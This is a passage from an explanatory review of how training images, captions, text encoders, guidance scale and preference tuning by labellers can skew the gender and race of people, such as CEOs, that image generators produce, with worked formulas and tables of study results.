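Two sets of images with the same number of men can still give different impressions of who has authority. The CEOs that Grok-2 and SDXL Turbo generated for Raza and colleagues were older white men. Studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed found that generators tend to put men in suits and women in skirts, and that gender also affects the objects and background in a picture.

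In an informal test in April 2026, a writer for Mind the Product asked ChatGPT for one photorealistic image for each of 11 jobs, using a new account with memory and personalisation turned off. The CEO was a white man in his mid-fifties, in a tailored navy suit, sitting in a corner office above a city skyline. The doctor was a white man in his early fifties who looked straight at the camera, with a diploma on the wall behind him. The nurse was a white woman in her late twenties, standing in a corridor. The scientist was a young woman at a lab bench, whom the writer took to be a junior technician.

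Pairs of jobs from the same workplace showed the difference in status more clearly. The chef was a white man of about 50 in a spotless white jacket, posing with his arms crossed. The line cook was a young Asian man in a backwards baseball cap, looking down at a plate. The line cook and a Latino janitor were the only people in the set who weren't white.

The writer concluded that age follows status almost perfectly, but the janitor, in his late fifties, was older than the CEO. With one image per job, any of these details could be a coincidence. A single image of a male CEO, for example, could easily come from a generator that draws men in only 60% of its images of CEOs. The age pattern did persist when the writer repeated the prompts with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The person's apparent age changed by less than ten years in 10 of the 11 cases, even though many of the people changed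 gender or race. An audit of only gender and race would have found a large change and missed that the people in senior jobs were still older.

Larger studies rarely measure pose or gaze, so it is unclear how common these differences are. The evidence on age is firmer. *BiasIG* found that age and race were the most skewed characteristics in images from the eight generators it tested.

### Why these counts don't identify a cause

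Auditors test a finished product, so they can't separate the effects of training images, preference tuning and software that alters the user's prompt. If 95% of the CEOs in a generator's images are men, the generator may have learned that share from its training images, or it may have learned a share of 80% that preference tuning then raised to 95%.

Comparing versions of an image generator doesn't isolate the cause of a change in its images, because developers usually change several things at once. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium differs from SDXL in much more than any single round of training, so the drop in its overall share of men can't be traced to a particular change. Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret, because Grok-2's all-male CEOs and DALL·E 3's mostly female ones come from systems with different training data, tuning and rules for handling prompts.

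The share of women in DALL·E 3's images varied widely between tests. Women made up 14% of the individuals in OpenAI's evaluation, 65% of the people in stereotypically male jobs when Wan and Chang requested one person at a time, and 70% of the CEOs in Raza and colleagues' test. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the first two figures. The prompts differed, and OpenAI's set included people without a job. The software that rewrites prompts before they reach DALL·E 3 may also have behaved differently in each test.

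If a company adds words such as "female" or "Asian" to some prompts, its product can show many women as CEOs even when the underlying generator and the reward model that helped train it both favour men. This makes it harder to infer labellers' biases from the product's images.

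## How much of the skew comes from training images and captions

A generator could show mostly male CEOs because its training images do, even if no labeller preferred men. Researchers can test this explanation on early versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on LAION's collections, because anyone can search the images and captions in them.

### The amplification paradox

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of 62 jobs with the share in its training data. For each job, they took a random sample of 500 training images whose captions named the job, and generated 500 images with each of four neutral prompts. They used CLIP to label perceived gender in both sets, and kept only images with one clearly visible face. In a check of 200 images, 98% of CLIP's labels matched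 the majority view of seven people.

The table gives the percentage of women in the training images and in the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Job | Training images | "Photo of the face of" | "Portrait photo of" | "Smiling" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 15.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| Professor | 28.2 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| Lawyer | 27.6 | 26.5 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| Doctor | 40.8 | 33.7 | 3.8 | 14.6 | 57.6 |
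| Manager | 13.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 29.7 | 42.8 |
| Surgeon | 30.2 | 82.5 | 15.6 | 67.6 | 82.5 |
| Supervisor | 65.2 | 18.3 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 14.9 |

Women made up about 15% of the CEOs in the training images, roughly half their 31% share of US chief executives. They made up only 5% of the generated CEOs, averaged over the four prompts. The training images were therefore already 35 points below parity, and the generated images were 45 points below. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had no preference tuning, so a generator can draw almost only male CEOs without anyone having chosen between its pictures, although LAION's aesthetic predictor had helped to select its training images.

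The other ten points are harder to explain, because training rewards a generator for imitating its data, not for exaggerating it. Seshadri and colleagues define amplification as

$$|G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For CEOs and the first prompt, this is 47.4 − 35, or 12.4 points. The average over all jobs and prompts was 12.6.

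Most of that average came from comparing neutral prompts, which never reveal gender, with training captions that often do. About 60% of the captions revealed the person's gender through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a name. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They indicated it for 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The captions that leave gender out are the ones most like the prompt "a photo of a mechanic". Women were 17.6% of all the mechanics in the training images, but these rates imply that they were only about 9% of the mechanics with such captions.

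When Seshadri and colleagues excluded captions that indicated gender, average amplification fell to 8.7 points. When they instead picked the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, it fell to 6.8 points, and with both changes it fell to 4.4. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, it was only 0.7 points. Low amplification is easy to achieve in that last test, because many of the captions specified a gender and the generator followed them 98% of the time. For captions that left gender open, amplification was 2.1 points.

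The study's main result is that most of the apparent amplification comes from comparing prompts with training captions that are worded differently. It did find some amplification that the wording couldn't explain, especially for "a portrait photo of", where 8.7 points remained even with the best-matched captions. Later papers sometimes cite the study for the opposite conclusion. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (Mansi, Kori and Leofante, 2026), for example, cites it as evidence that training amplifies bias.

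However, the averages leave out every case in which the majority gender switched between the training images and the output. For instance, women made up 65% of supervisors in the training images but at most 18% in the generated ones, whichever of the four prompts was used. The researchers have no explanation for this switch. A low average therefore doesn't guarantee that the generator reproduced the gender balance of its training data for any particular job. The published figures for individual jobs, including CEO, cover only the comparison with random captions.

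Studies also disagree about surgeons. Seshadri and colleagues found women in 82% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated for "a photo of the face of a surgeon", but Gupta and Brown found at most 22% women among surgeons from the same version. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers. Seshadri and colleagues also discarded images with obscured faces, which probably removed many surgeons in masks.

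### Predicting a generator's bias from its data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test, which covered thousands of words for kinds of people. LAION-400M is an earlier collection of about 400 million image–text pairs. The researchers used software to find the people in it and label almost 200 million of them by perceived gender and race. About 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, and most of the rest were unclear.

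For each word, such as "sailor" or "client", they took the training images with that word in the caption that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They then had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 each make 100 images for each of 3,710 words. For the words common enough in the captions to measure, a straight-line fit from the training share to the generated share gave an $R^2$ of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The gender balance of a word's training images therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation between words in the generated images' gender balance.

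$R^2$ measures how well the data predict differences between words, so it doesn't follow that training images cause two-thirds of the skew in pictures of CEOs. If something else moved every word's share ten points towards men, $R^2$ would stay the same. Neither version had preference tuning, so we can't use the fit to estimate how much such tuning would add to the skew in a newer generator.

The unexplained third could still come from the data, because a word can pick up a male association indirectly, from other words that often appear near it. Some of the variation is noise, since 100 images give only a rough estimate of each share. Some may also arise because Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, not from LAION-400M. Girrbach and colleagues also tried curved fits, which raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

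The evidence on race is much weaker. White people were the largest labelled group in LAION-400M, about four times as numerous as Black people, the next largest. Training data may well explain why generated CEOs are so often white, but the words appeared too rarely with people who weren't white for the researchers to reach a conclusion about how racial bias passes from data to model.

### People and machines as caption writers

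Captions add stereotypes to those already in the images. The photo collection Flickr30K has more than 30,000 images, each with five descriptions by crowdworkers, and its creators assumed that the workers described only what they could see. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) found many descriptions that went further. One photo shows a blonde woman and a bald man with his arms crossed, looking at each other. Two of the five workers called the man her boss, and a third described a manager talking to an employee. A model trained on captions like these could learn to associate "boss" with men, even though the photo shows one man and one woman.

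van Miltenburg found such cases by browsing, so they don't show how common the habit is. The exception is a count of babies. Workers mentioned race in about 1% of the photos of white babies, compared with 5% for Asian babies and 11% for Black babies. The numbers are small (three Asian babies and four Black ones), but the pattern resembles the one for mechanics. If people caption photos of executives in the same way, "CEO" without an adjective will go mainly with white men, and captions for everyone else will more often say "female CEO" or "Black CEO". A neutral prompt then calls up the first group.

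*Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German speakers, like English speakers, made unwarranted guesses throughout their descriptions, such as assuming that a woman with an infant was the mother.

Captions written by machines also contain stereotypes. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared the short human captions in COCO, another photo collection, with three sets of machine-enriched captions for the same images. It measured stereotyping by how much more accurately a classifier could identify a person's gender from the enriched captions than from the human ones. The scores were 17.4 for the longest captions, 14.3 for the next longest and 1.2 for the shortest. The enriched captions also got the person's gender wrong in 1.4% to 3.2% of cases.

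Part of the increase may be due to caption length. The longest captions averaged 166 tokens (words or parts of words), against 11 for the human ones, which gives a classifier many more clues. The zero for human captions is only a reference point and doesn't mean they are unbiased. Hirota and colleagues then trained captioning models on each set and found that gender bias grew by 30.9% on average, but they didn't train an image generator.

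Machine captions may affect pictures of CEOs more by omitting job titles than by what they include. One caption published by Girrbach and colleagues describes a woman in a dark blazer in what appears to be a professional headshot, but doesn't give her job. If most machine captions are like this, the training data will specify gender nearly every time and a job title much less often. The prompt "a photo of a CEO" would then be even less like the training text than it was for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Seshadri and colleagues instead recommend rewriting captions to resemble what users type.

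### CLIP's associations

Before a generator can use a prompt, a text encoder has to turn it into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP for this, and the newer FLUX.1-dev uses CLIP and a second encoder, T5, according to *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026). Developers often use an encoder that someone else trained and leave it unchanged, so a generator can inherit associations from images and captions that were never in its own training data.

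*LightFair* (2025) measured these associations by comparing CLIP's embedding of a job with the average embeddings of male and female images. "CEO" was closer to the male images and "Nurse" to the female ones. Across 80 jobs, with 500 generated images for each, jobs with a larger difference between the two distances tended to have more skewed images. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) looked beyond jobs and found that neutral prompts had embeddings closer to those of masculine prompts than to those of feminine ones, in three versions of Stable Diffusion with two different CLIP encoders.

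CLIP's associations also largely follow web captions. Girrbach and colleagues tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and found that co-occurrence in the captions predicted 57% to 71% of the variation in the models' gender associations, depending on the test images. But a correlation between CLIP's associations and a generator's output doesn't establish that CLIP caused the skew, because both models may have learned it from similar web pages. Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate CLIP's contribution from that of the training images, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses OpenAI's original CLIP and OpenAI hasn't released that model's training data.

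*Bias Begets Bias* reports an experiment that separates the effect of the images from that of the text. The researchers trained a small image generator from scratch on 36,000 synthetic images of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. But the text embeddings came from an older word model in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" to "man". Women made up 59.6% of the generated nurses, 50.4% of the people and 44.6% of the philosophers.

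A biased encoder can therefore skew a generator even when its training images are balanced, but the effect here was small. The result for nurses, based on only 109 usable images, is just outside the range expected by chance, and the result for philosophers, based on 130, is within that range. The generator was also tiny, producing images of 64 by 64 pixels, and it didn't use CLIP. An effect of 5 to 10 points is much smaller than the skew in Stable Diffusion's images of CEOs, 95% of which show men, which suggests that the training images matter more.

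Reward models built from CLIP can inherit the same associations. *Bias Begets Bias* found that CLIP can rate a balanced generator's images as a worse match for their prompts than a skewed generator's.

Many newer generators use a large language model to process the prompt, which may worsen the skew. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found larger demographic skews in these generators than in those without a language model, with the largest in Qwen-Image. When the researchers decoded the language model's internal version of job prompts into text, the demographic details in that text matched the image 64% of the time. Developers usually tune language models on people's judgements of text, so skew from the language model could come from web data, from labellers who never saw an image, or from both.

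### Skew that neither the data nor labellers explain

Even without captions or labellers, a generator doesn't reproduce its training data exactly. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) trained a face generator on FairFace, a set of photos chosen to be balanced, and got a higher share of men than the data contained. With another set, FFHQ, the generator overrepresented women instead. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (2023) also found that women were overrepresented with FFHQ, by an amount that varied with the number of training images. Such differences could add to the skew in pictures of CEOs, but there is no sign that they consistently favour men.

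A setting called the guidance scale has a more consistent effect. At each step of generation, the network makes one prediction with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between them. In Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, the target is written as

$$p^w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

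where $x$ is the image, $y$ the prompt and $w$ the guidance scale. Suppose that gender were the only thing that varied between images, that an empty prompt gave equal numbers of men and women, and that the network had learned from its data that 85% of CEOs are men. With $w = 1$, it would draw 85% men. With $w = 2$, the odds of 85 to 15 would be squared, and 97% of the CEOs would be men. Real images vary in many other ways, so the actual effect is weaker.

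Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance scales for 25 jobs and four prompt wordings. In FLUX.2, a higher scale increased the majority gender's share in 96% of the job–prompt combinations for mostly male jobs, but in only 40% for mostly female ones. Where the share increased, it rose by an average of 18 percentage points for mostly male jobs and 13 for mostly female ones. The imbalance was smaller in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers attribute this difference between male and female jobs to the empty prompt, which skews towards women in both generators. Guidance pushes images away from what the empty prompt produces, and therefore towards men. When the researchers shifted the empty prompt towards men, the imbalance shrank.

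The network's weights stayed the same, so labellers can't have caused these changes. But guidance exaggerates any skew the network already has, including skew added by preference tuning. A comparison of a generator before and after tuning therefore has to use the same guidance scale for both versions, and ideally should be repeated at other scales.

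## How a slight preference among labellers can become a large skew

Training images probably explain much of the skew in pictures of CEOs, but preference tuning can add to it, and labellers don't need strong biases for the addition to be large. Suppose they compare many pairs of equally good CEO pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and choose the man 55% of the time. After 100 pairs, it would be hard to tell such a labeller from someone tossing a coin. Yet the standard formulas for preference tuning imply that this preference could turn a generator that draws men in 70% of its CEO pictures into one that draws them in about 95%. (The 55% and the 70% are made up for the example.)

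### From choices to a reward gap

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a labeller prefers image A to image B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the images' rewards, or scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Working backwards, labellers who choose the man 55% of the time imply a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A reward model that learned these choices perfectly would score a male CEO 0.20 higher than an equally good female one. That is a small gap: an image that labellers prefer nine times in ten leads by 2.2.

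Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) proved in *BA-DPO* that the votes alone can't show whether such a gap comes from labellers' shared bias towards some feature or from that feature making the output better, because both explanations always fit the votes equally well. Someone therefore has to decide that a CEO's gender shouldn't count as quality.

### What tuning does with the gap

Preference tuning usually tries to raise the average reward while keeping the generator close to the base model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the base model's probability of producing image $x$ for a prompt, and $\pi(x)$ is the tuned model's, the goal is to maximise

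$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The second sum, called the KL divergence, grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best solution. Differentiate with respect to $\pi(x)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities add up to 1, and set the result to zero:

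$$r(x) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\ln \pi(x) = \ln \pi_0(x) + r(x)/\beta$ plus a constant, so

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

In the CEO example, tuning therefore multiplies the odds of drawing a man by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. The base model's odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is 1.22, and the share of men rises to 74%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 7.4, and the share rises to about 95%.

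The table shows the share of men after tuning for other preferences and penalties, always starting from 70%.

| Labellers choose the man | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 48% | 68% | 61% | 51% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 52% | 72% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 74% | 86% | 95% |
| 60% | 78% | 95% | 99% |

If labellers are indifferent, the share stays at 70% whatever the penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the same point about any two outputs with equal rewards: tuning leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the base model. A neutral reward model would therefore preserve a skew that came from the training images. To reach parity, labellers would have to choose the man about 48% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and only 30% of the time at $\beta = 1$.

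The effect of tuning also depends on how skewed the base model already is. With the same 55% preference and $\beta = 0.1$, tuning would raise the share of men from 50% to 88% in a balanced model, but only from 95% to 99% in a model as skewed as Stable Diffusion 1.4 was in the test by Seshadri and colleagues. The odds of drawing a man grow by the same factor in both cases, so a strong effect of tuning can appear as only a small change in an already skewed model.

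The effect of a $\beta$ of 0.1 varies between systems, because reward models score on different scales and only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. With that value and the reward scale used here, labellers who chose the man 501 times in 1,000 would be enough to push the share of men from 70% to 99%, if training ever got that far.

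### Majority votes and repeated selection

A developer may ask several labellers about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This reduces noise, but it also magnifies a shared preference. If each of three labellers independently chooses the man with probability $q = 0.55$, the majority chooses him with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.575$$

With five labellers, the majority chooses the man in 59.3% of pairs. At $\beta = 0.1$, men would make up 95% of the tuned model's images if the developer trained on individual votes, 98% if it used the majority vote of three labellers, and 99% with five. Majority voting increases the skew only if labellers disagree about the same pair. If they all choose the man in the same 55 pairs out of 100 and the woman in the other 45, the majority also chooses the man in 55.

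A preference can also grow when developers retrain generators on images that people have picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each prompt. Users enlarge the one they like, and a public dataset called JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures.

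In the simplest version, the generator draws two CEOs, a person keeps one, and the next generator learns only from the kept pictures. Both pictures show men with probability $p^2$, and one shows a man and the other a woman with probability $2p(1-p)$. In the mixed pairs, the person keeps the man with probability $q$. The next generator's share of men is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

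Starting from 70% with $q = 0.55$, one round gives only 72%, but ten rounds give 87% and twenty give 95%. The percentage rises faster when more pictures are offered, reaching 73% after one round with four per prompt. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with a very large number of pictures to choose from, $t$ rounds have the same effect as preference tuning with $\beta = 1/t$, so ten rounds would reach 95%.

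They also tested repeated selection on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, such as planes. In each round, their generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 for retraining. When the chooser favoured images a classifier recognised as planes, planes came to dominate the output within ten rounds. In another run, the chooser favoured any image the classifier was confident about, whatever the category. The categories' shares still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. A score for image quality could shift the gender balance in the same way if it happened to be higher for pictures of men.

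Adding real images largely prevented this. When two-thirds of the training images in each round were real, the categories stayed roughly equal. If the CEO example used the same mixture and 70% of the real images showed men, the share of men would settle at about 71%, so the real images would limit the drift but preserve their own skew.

### Preference collapse

Without a penalty, the size of a preference no longer matters. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of labellers who prefer one answer to another by 51% to 49%. A language model tuned only to maximise the reward would always give the answer that 51% prefer. They call this loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

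Their main criticism, though, is of the penalty. They want the tuned model to reproduce the labellers' split, which in the CEO example would mean 55% men. At $\beta = 1$ the formula gives 74%, because the penalty carries over the base model's skew, which even a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent. They argue that stopping training early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training objective is still wrong.

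Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that rewards variety. This reduced the mismatch between the tuned model's probabilities and the reward model's by 29% in the language model Llama-2-7B. They had to restrict the method to answers that were reasonably likely under the base model, because the unrestricted version made a smaller model's text far less natural. An image generator would need a similar restriction, since most possible arrangements of pixels are static.

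Later papers differ on how far the penalty protects variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any penalty above zero, everything the base model can produce keeps some probability. The two results are compatible, but the guarantee is weak. In the CEO example, women would still appear at $\beta = 0.05$, but in fewer than 1% of the pictures.

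Collapse is also not inevitable in practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some language models produce more varied output than the text they are supposed to match. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that labellers tend to prefer answers that the base model already considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. If the same is true of images, labellers may prefer pictures of male CEOs partly because they look more typical, and that preference would usually reinforce the base model's skew.

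Image generators lose variety under preference tuning. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tuned generators that converge on a single style or on overexposed pictures, and attributes this to biases in the reward models. Those examples concern style, but Cai and colleagues found that tuning a video generator shifted the gender balance of its output in the direction its reward model favoured.

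### Labellers who disagree

Labellers could choose the man 55% of the time because they all lean slightly towards men, or because 55% of them always choose the man and 45% always choose the woman. Developers usually pool the choices without recording who made them, so the reward model learns the same gap of 0.20 either way.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when labellers' preferences are pooled in this way, standard training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the alternatives. This reflects how many people prefer something but gives little weight to how much they care. In the paper's example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot stops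 mentioning the grants, which saves the majority a little time but deprives the minority of information that matters much more to them. Similarly, if 55% of labellers slightly preferred images of male CEOs and 45% strongly preferred images of female ones, the reward model would still favour men. The paper also proves that no method can reliably recover the average strength of people's preferences from comparisons alone.

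Xiao and colleagues report that Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who proposed the MaxMin-RLHF method, argue that no single reward function can represent diverse preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues thus blame the reward model, while Xiao and colleagues blame the tuning objective. Both could contribute, but only the tuning objective would matter if labellers all leaned the same way. Ferrara and colleagues tested a method designed for disagreements between groups of labellers, and it removed only 4–18% of a skew caused mainly by a bias that most labellers shared.

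To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tried this on chatbot data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harm, but 53% when they combined the two. Random mistakes by labellers can also lower this figure, so a low figure doesn't prove that a group is divided. Recording who made each choice is more informative. Ferrara and colleagues estimated the bias of each of 60 simulated labellers, and their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values.

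### How far real training goes

The CEO calculation assumes that the pictures are equally good, that the reward gap is the same for all of them, and that training reaches the optimum.

Real pairs usually differ in quality, which makes a slight gender preference hard to see. If labellers choose a picture 90% of the time because the other has malformed hands, a gender preference that adds 0.20 to its lead raises that only to 92%. But at the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, the preference would still multiply the odds of drawing a man by 7.4 if pictures of men and women varied in quality in the same way. If the base model drew male CEOs better because it had seen more of them, even unbiased labellers would push up the share of men.

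The gap probably also varies with the setting. Labellers might favour men in a boardroom but not in a plain headshot. A reward model has to learn the gap from limited data. Distinguishing a 55% preference from indifference takes about 380 comparisons between male and female CEOs, and a general preference dataset may not contain that many. If it doesn't, the reward model would have to generalise from other jobs or rely on associations it learned earlier.

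The clearest evidence on whether training reaches the optimum comes from text. Ferrara and colleagues took a small language model that signed its answers with women's and men's names equally often, and tuned it on choices by simulated labellers. The labellers' average bias towards women's names was about 1.0, which corresponds to choosing them in roughly 73% of otherwise equal pairs. The tuning method, direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum. With $\beta = 0.1$, the share of women's names rose from 50% to 96%.

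This confirms that a moderate shared bias can produce an extreme skew from a balanced start. But the formula predicts odds of thousands to one, and the actual odds were about 27 to 1. Measured in log odds, training produced roughly a third of the predicted shift. If tuning an image generator also produced a third of the predicted shift, the CEO example would end at 82% men instead of 95%.

Ferrara and colleagues also used choices by 227 real labellers, who preferred longer answers and answers with formatting such as headings and lists. When only one of the two answers had a given feature, labellers chose that answer about 73% of the time. Tuning the same small model on these choices made its answers a third longer, but the share with formatting rose only from 58% to 62%, which could be due to chance. Two almost equally strong preferences had very different effects, so even an accurate measure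 of labellers' preference for male CEOs wouldn't be enough to predict how much tuning would change the pictures.

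## Who the labellers were and what they were asked to judge

Labellers are more likely to share a bias if they resemble one another or follow the same instructions. Researchers have documented both conditions for some widely used datasets.

### The raters behind LAION's aesthetic predictor

Taylor and colleagues traced the origins of the aesthetic predictor that helped select images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They used code, datasets, a blog post and a ten-minute video that search engines don't index. Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor alone and trained it on three sets of ratings.

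| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Mean ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Members of an English-language photography contest site, 2002–2012 | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 LAION volunteers | 1.5 |

Each contest score is the average of many people's votes, but most images in the other two sets had only one rating. Training used each image's average score, so one volunteer's rating could count as much as the average of 210 contest votes. The 50 most active enthusiasts gave 87.4% of the ratings in the Simulacra set, and at most 312 people supplied the scores for 40% of the training images.

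Little is known about these people. The makers of the Simulacra set didn't survey its raters, but assumed that most lived in the United States or Europe and warned that their taste would lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. It is unclear who the LAION-Logos volunteers were. Taylor and colleagues infer that the contest voters were mostly Western because the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. None of this establishes how many raters were men.

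The three sets also measured different things. LAION described the predictor's score as a rating of how much people like an image, from 1 to 10. The contest voters judged how good a photo was for a given theme, such as skyscapes, and photos on unpleasant themes tended to score lower. Averaging the votes hid disagreement, which was greatest over unconventional photos.

Contest voters and volunteers supplied the ratings for the predictor. Taylor and colleagues argue that it has a "male gaze", partly because one man designed it to his own taste, but that reason applies only to Schuhmann's choices about the model and the mix of data. He chose the type of model by looking at its results, and decided by "subjective taste" to include each dataset once.

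### Which images the predictor favoured

To see what the predictor rewarded, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions of the 1.2 billion images that it had scored at 4.5 or more. For words such as "woman", they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the word and a score of at least 6.5:

$$\text{PMI}(w, H) = \log \frac{P(w, H)}{P(w)\,P(H)} = \log \frac{P(H \mid w)}{P(H)}$$

Here $w$ means that the caption contains the word, and $H$ means that the image scores at least 6.5. About one image in 1,900 scores that high. A word's PMI is 0 if images with that word in the caption score that high as often as images overall, positive if they do so more often, and negative if they do so less often. The word "white" had a PMI of −0.95, so images with that word in the caption reached 6.5 only 39% as often as average if the logarithm is natural, or 52% as often if it is base 2.

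"Woman" and "women" together had the highest PMI of all the identity terms tested, and appeared in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions. Terms for men and for LGBTQ+ people had negative PMIs. High-scoring captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists and Christians more often than expected, and Jews and Muslims less often.

PMI is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many images are involved. The terms for white and Latino people had the same PMI, but the first appeared in 9,617 high-scoring captions and the second in only 26. "Transgender" appeared in nine and "nonbinary" in none.

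Captions are also an imperfect guide to who is in the pictures. A headshot captioned "our new CEO" counts towards neither gender, and caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected, as Seshadri and colleagues found for mechanics. Taylor and colleagues similarly point out that a low score for "Caucasian" may only mean that people seldom write the word.

PMI also doesn't separate the effect of gender from the effects of other features. The predictor favoured realistic portraits and landscapes, and many of its top images came from websites where artists and photographers show their work. If women appear more often in that kind of photography, the predictor could favour pictures of women without responding to gender.

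The same difficulty affects the evidence of Western taste. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and only 177 scored at least 6.5. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 6,191 images from the department covering Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. These results would fit a mostly Western group of raters, but the predictor also gave low scores to three-dimensional objects in general, including European sculpture. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found that the predictor strongly preferred oil paintings, and they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated images.

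The caption results don't rule out an effect on CEOs, because Taylor and colleagues didn't look at jobs. A filter could keep many glamorous portraits of women and still remove most pictures of women running companies. Developers have used the images scoring above 6.5 mainly for fine-tuning, and the audit also didn't measure how the looser cut-off of 4.5 changed the gender balance.

### How researchers collected the main preference datasets

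The preference data used for tuning came from other groups of labellers. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) gathered choices from volunteers for *Pick-a-Pic*. Xu, Liu and colleagues hired labellers for ImageRewardDB, the data behind ImageReward. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) also hired labellers for HPDv2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, as did Ma and colleagues for its successor, HPDv3.

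| Dataset | Labellers | Task | Handling of disagreement | Reported demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 website users | Pick the preferred image, or a tie | One user makes each choice | None |
| ImageRewardDB | Staff hired through a labelling company | Rank by match to prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | Inspectors check each ranking | 95.8% college-educated |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors, including 7 checkers | Rank by aesthetic appeal and match to prompt | One labeller ranks each training group | 56% women, 88% aged 18–35 |
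| HPDv3 | Hired team | Pick the preferred image, weighing detail, artistry and other qualities | 9–19 labellers judge each pair, and only pairs with high agreement are kept | 56% women, 89% aged 18–40 |

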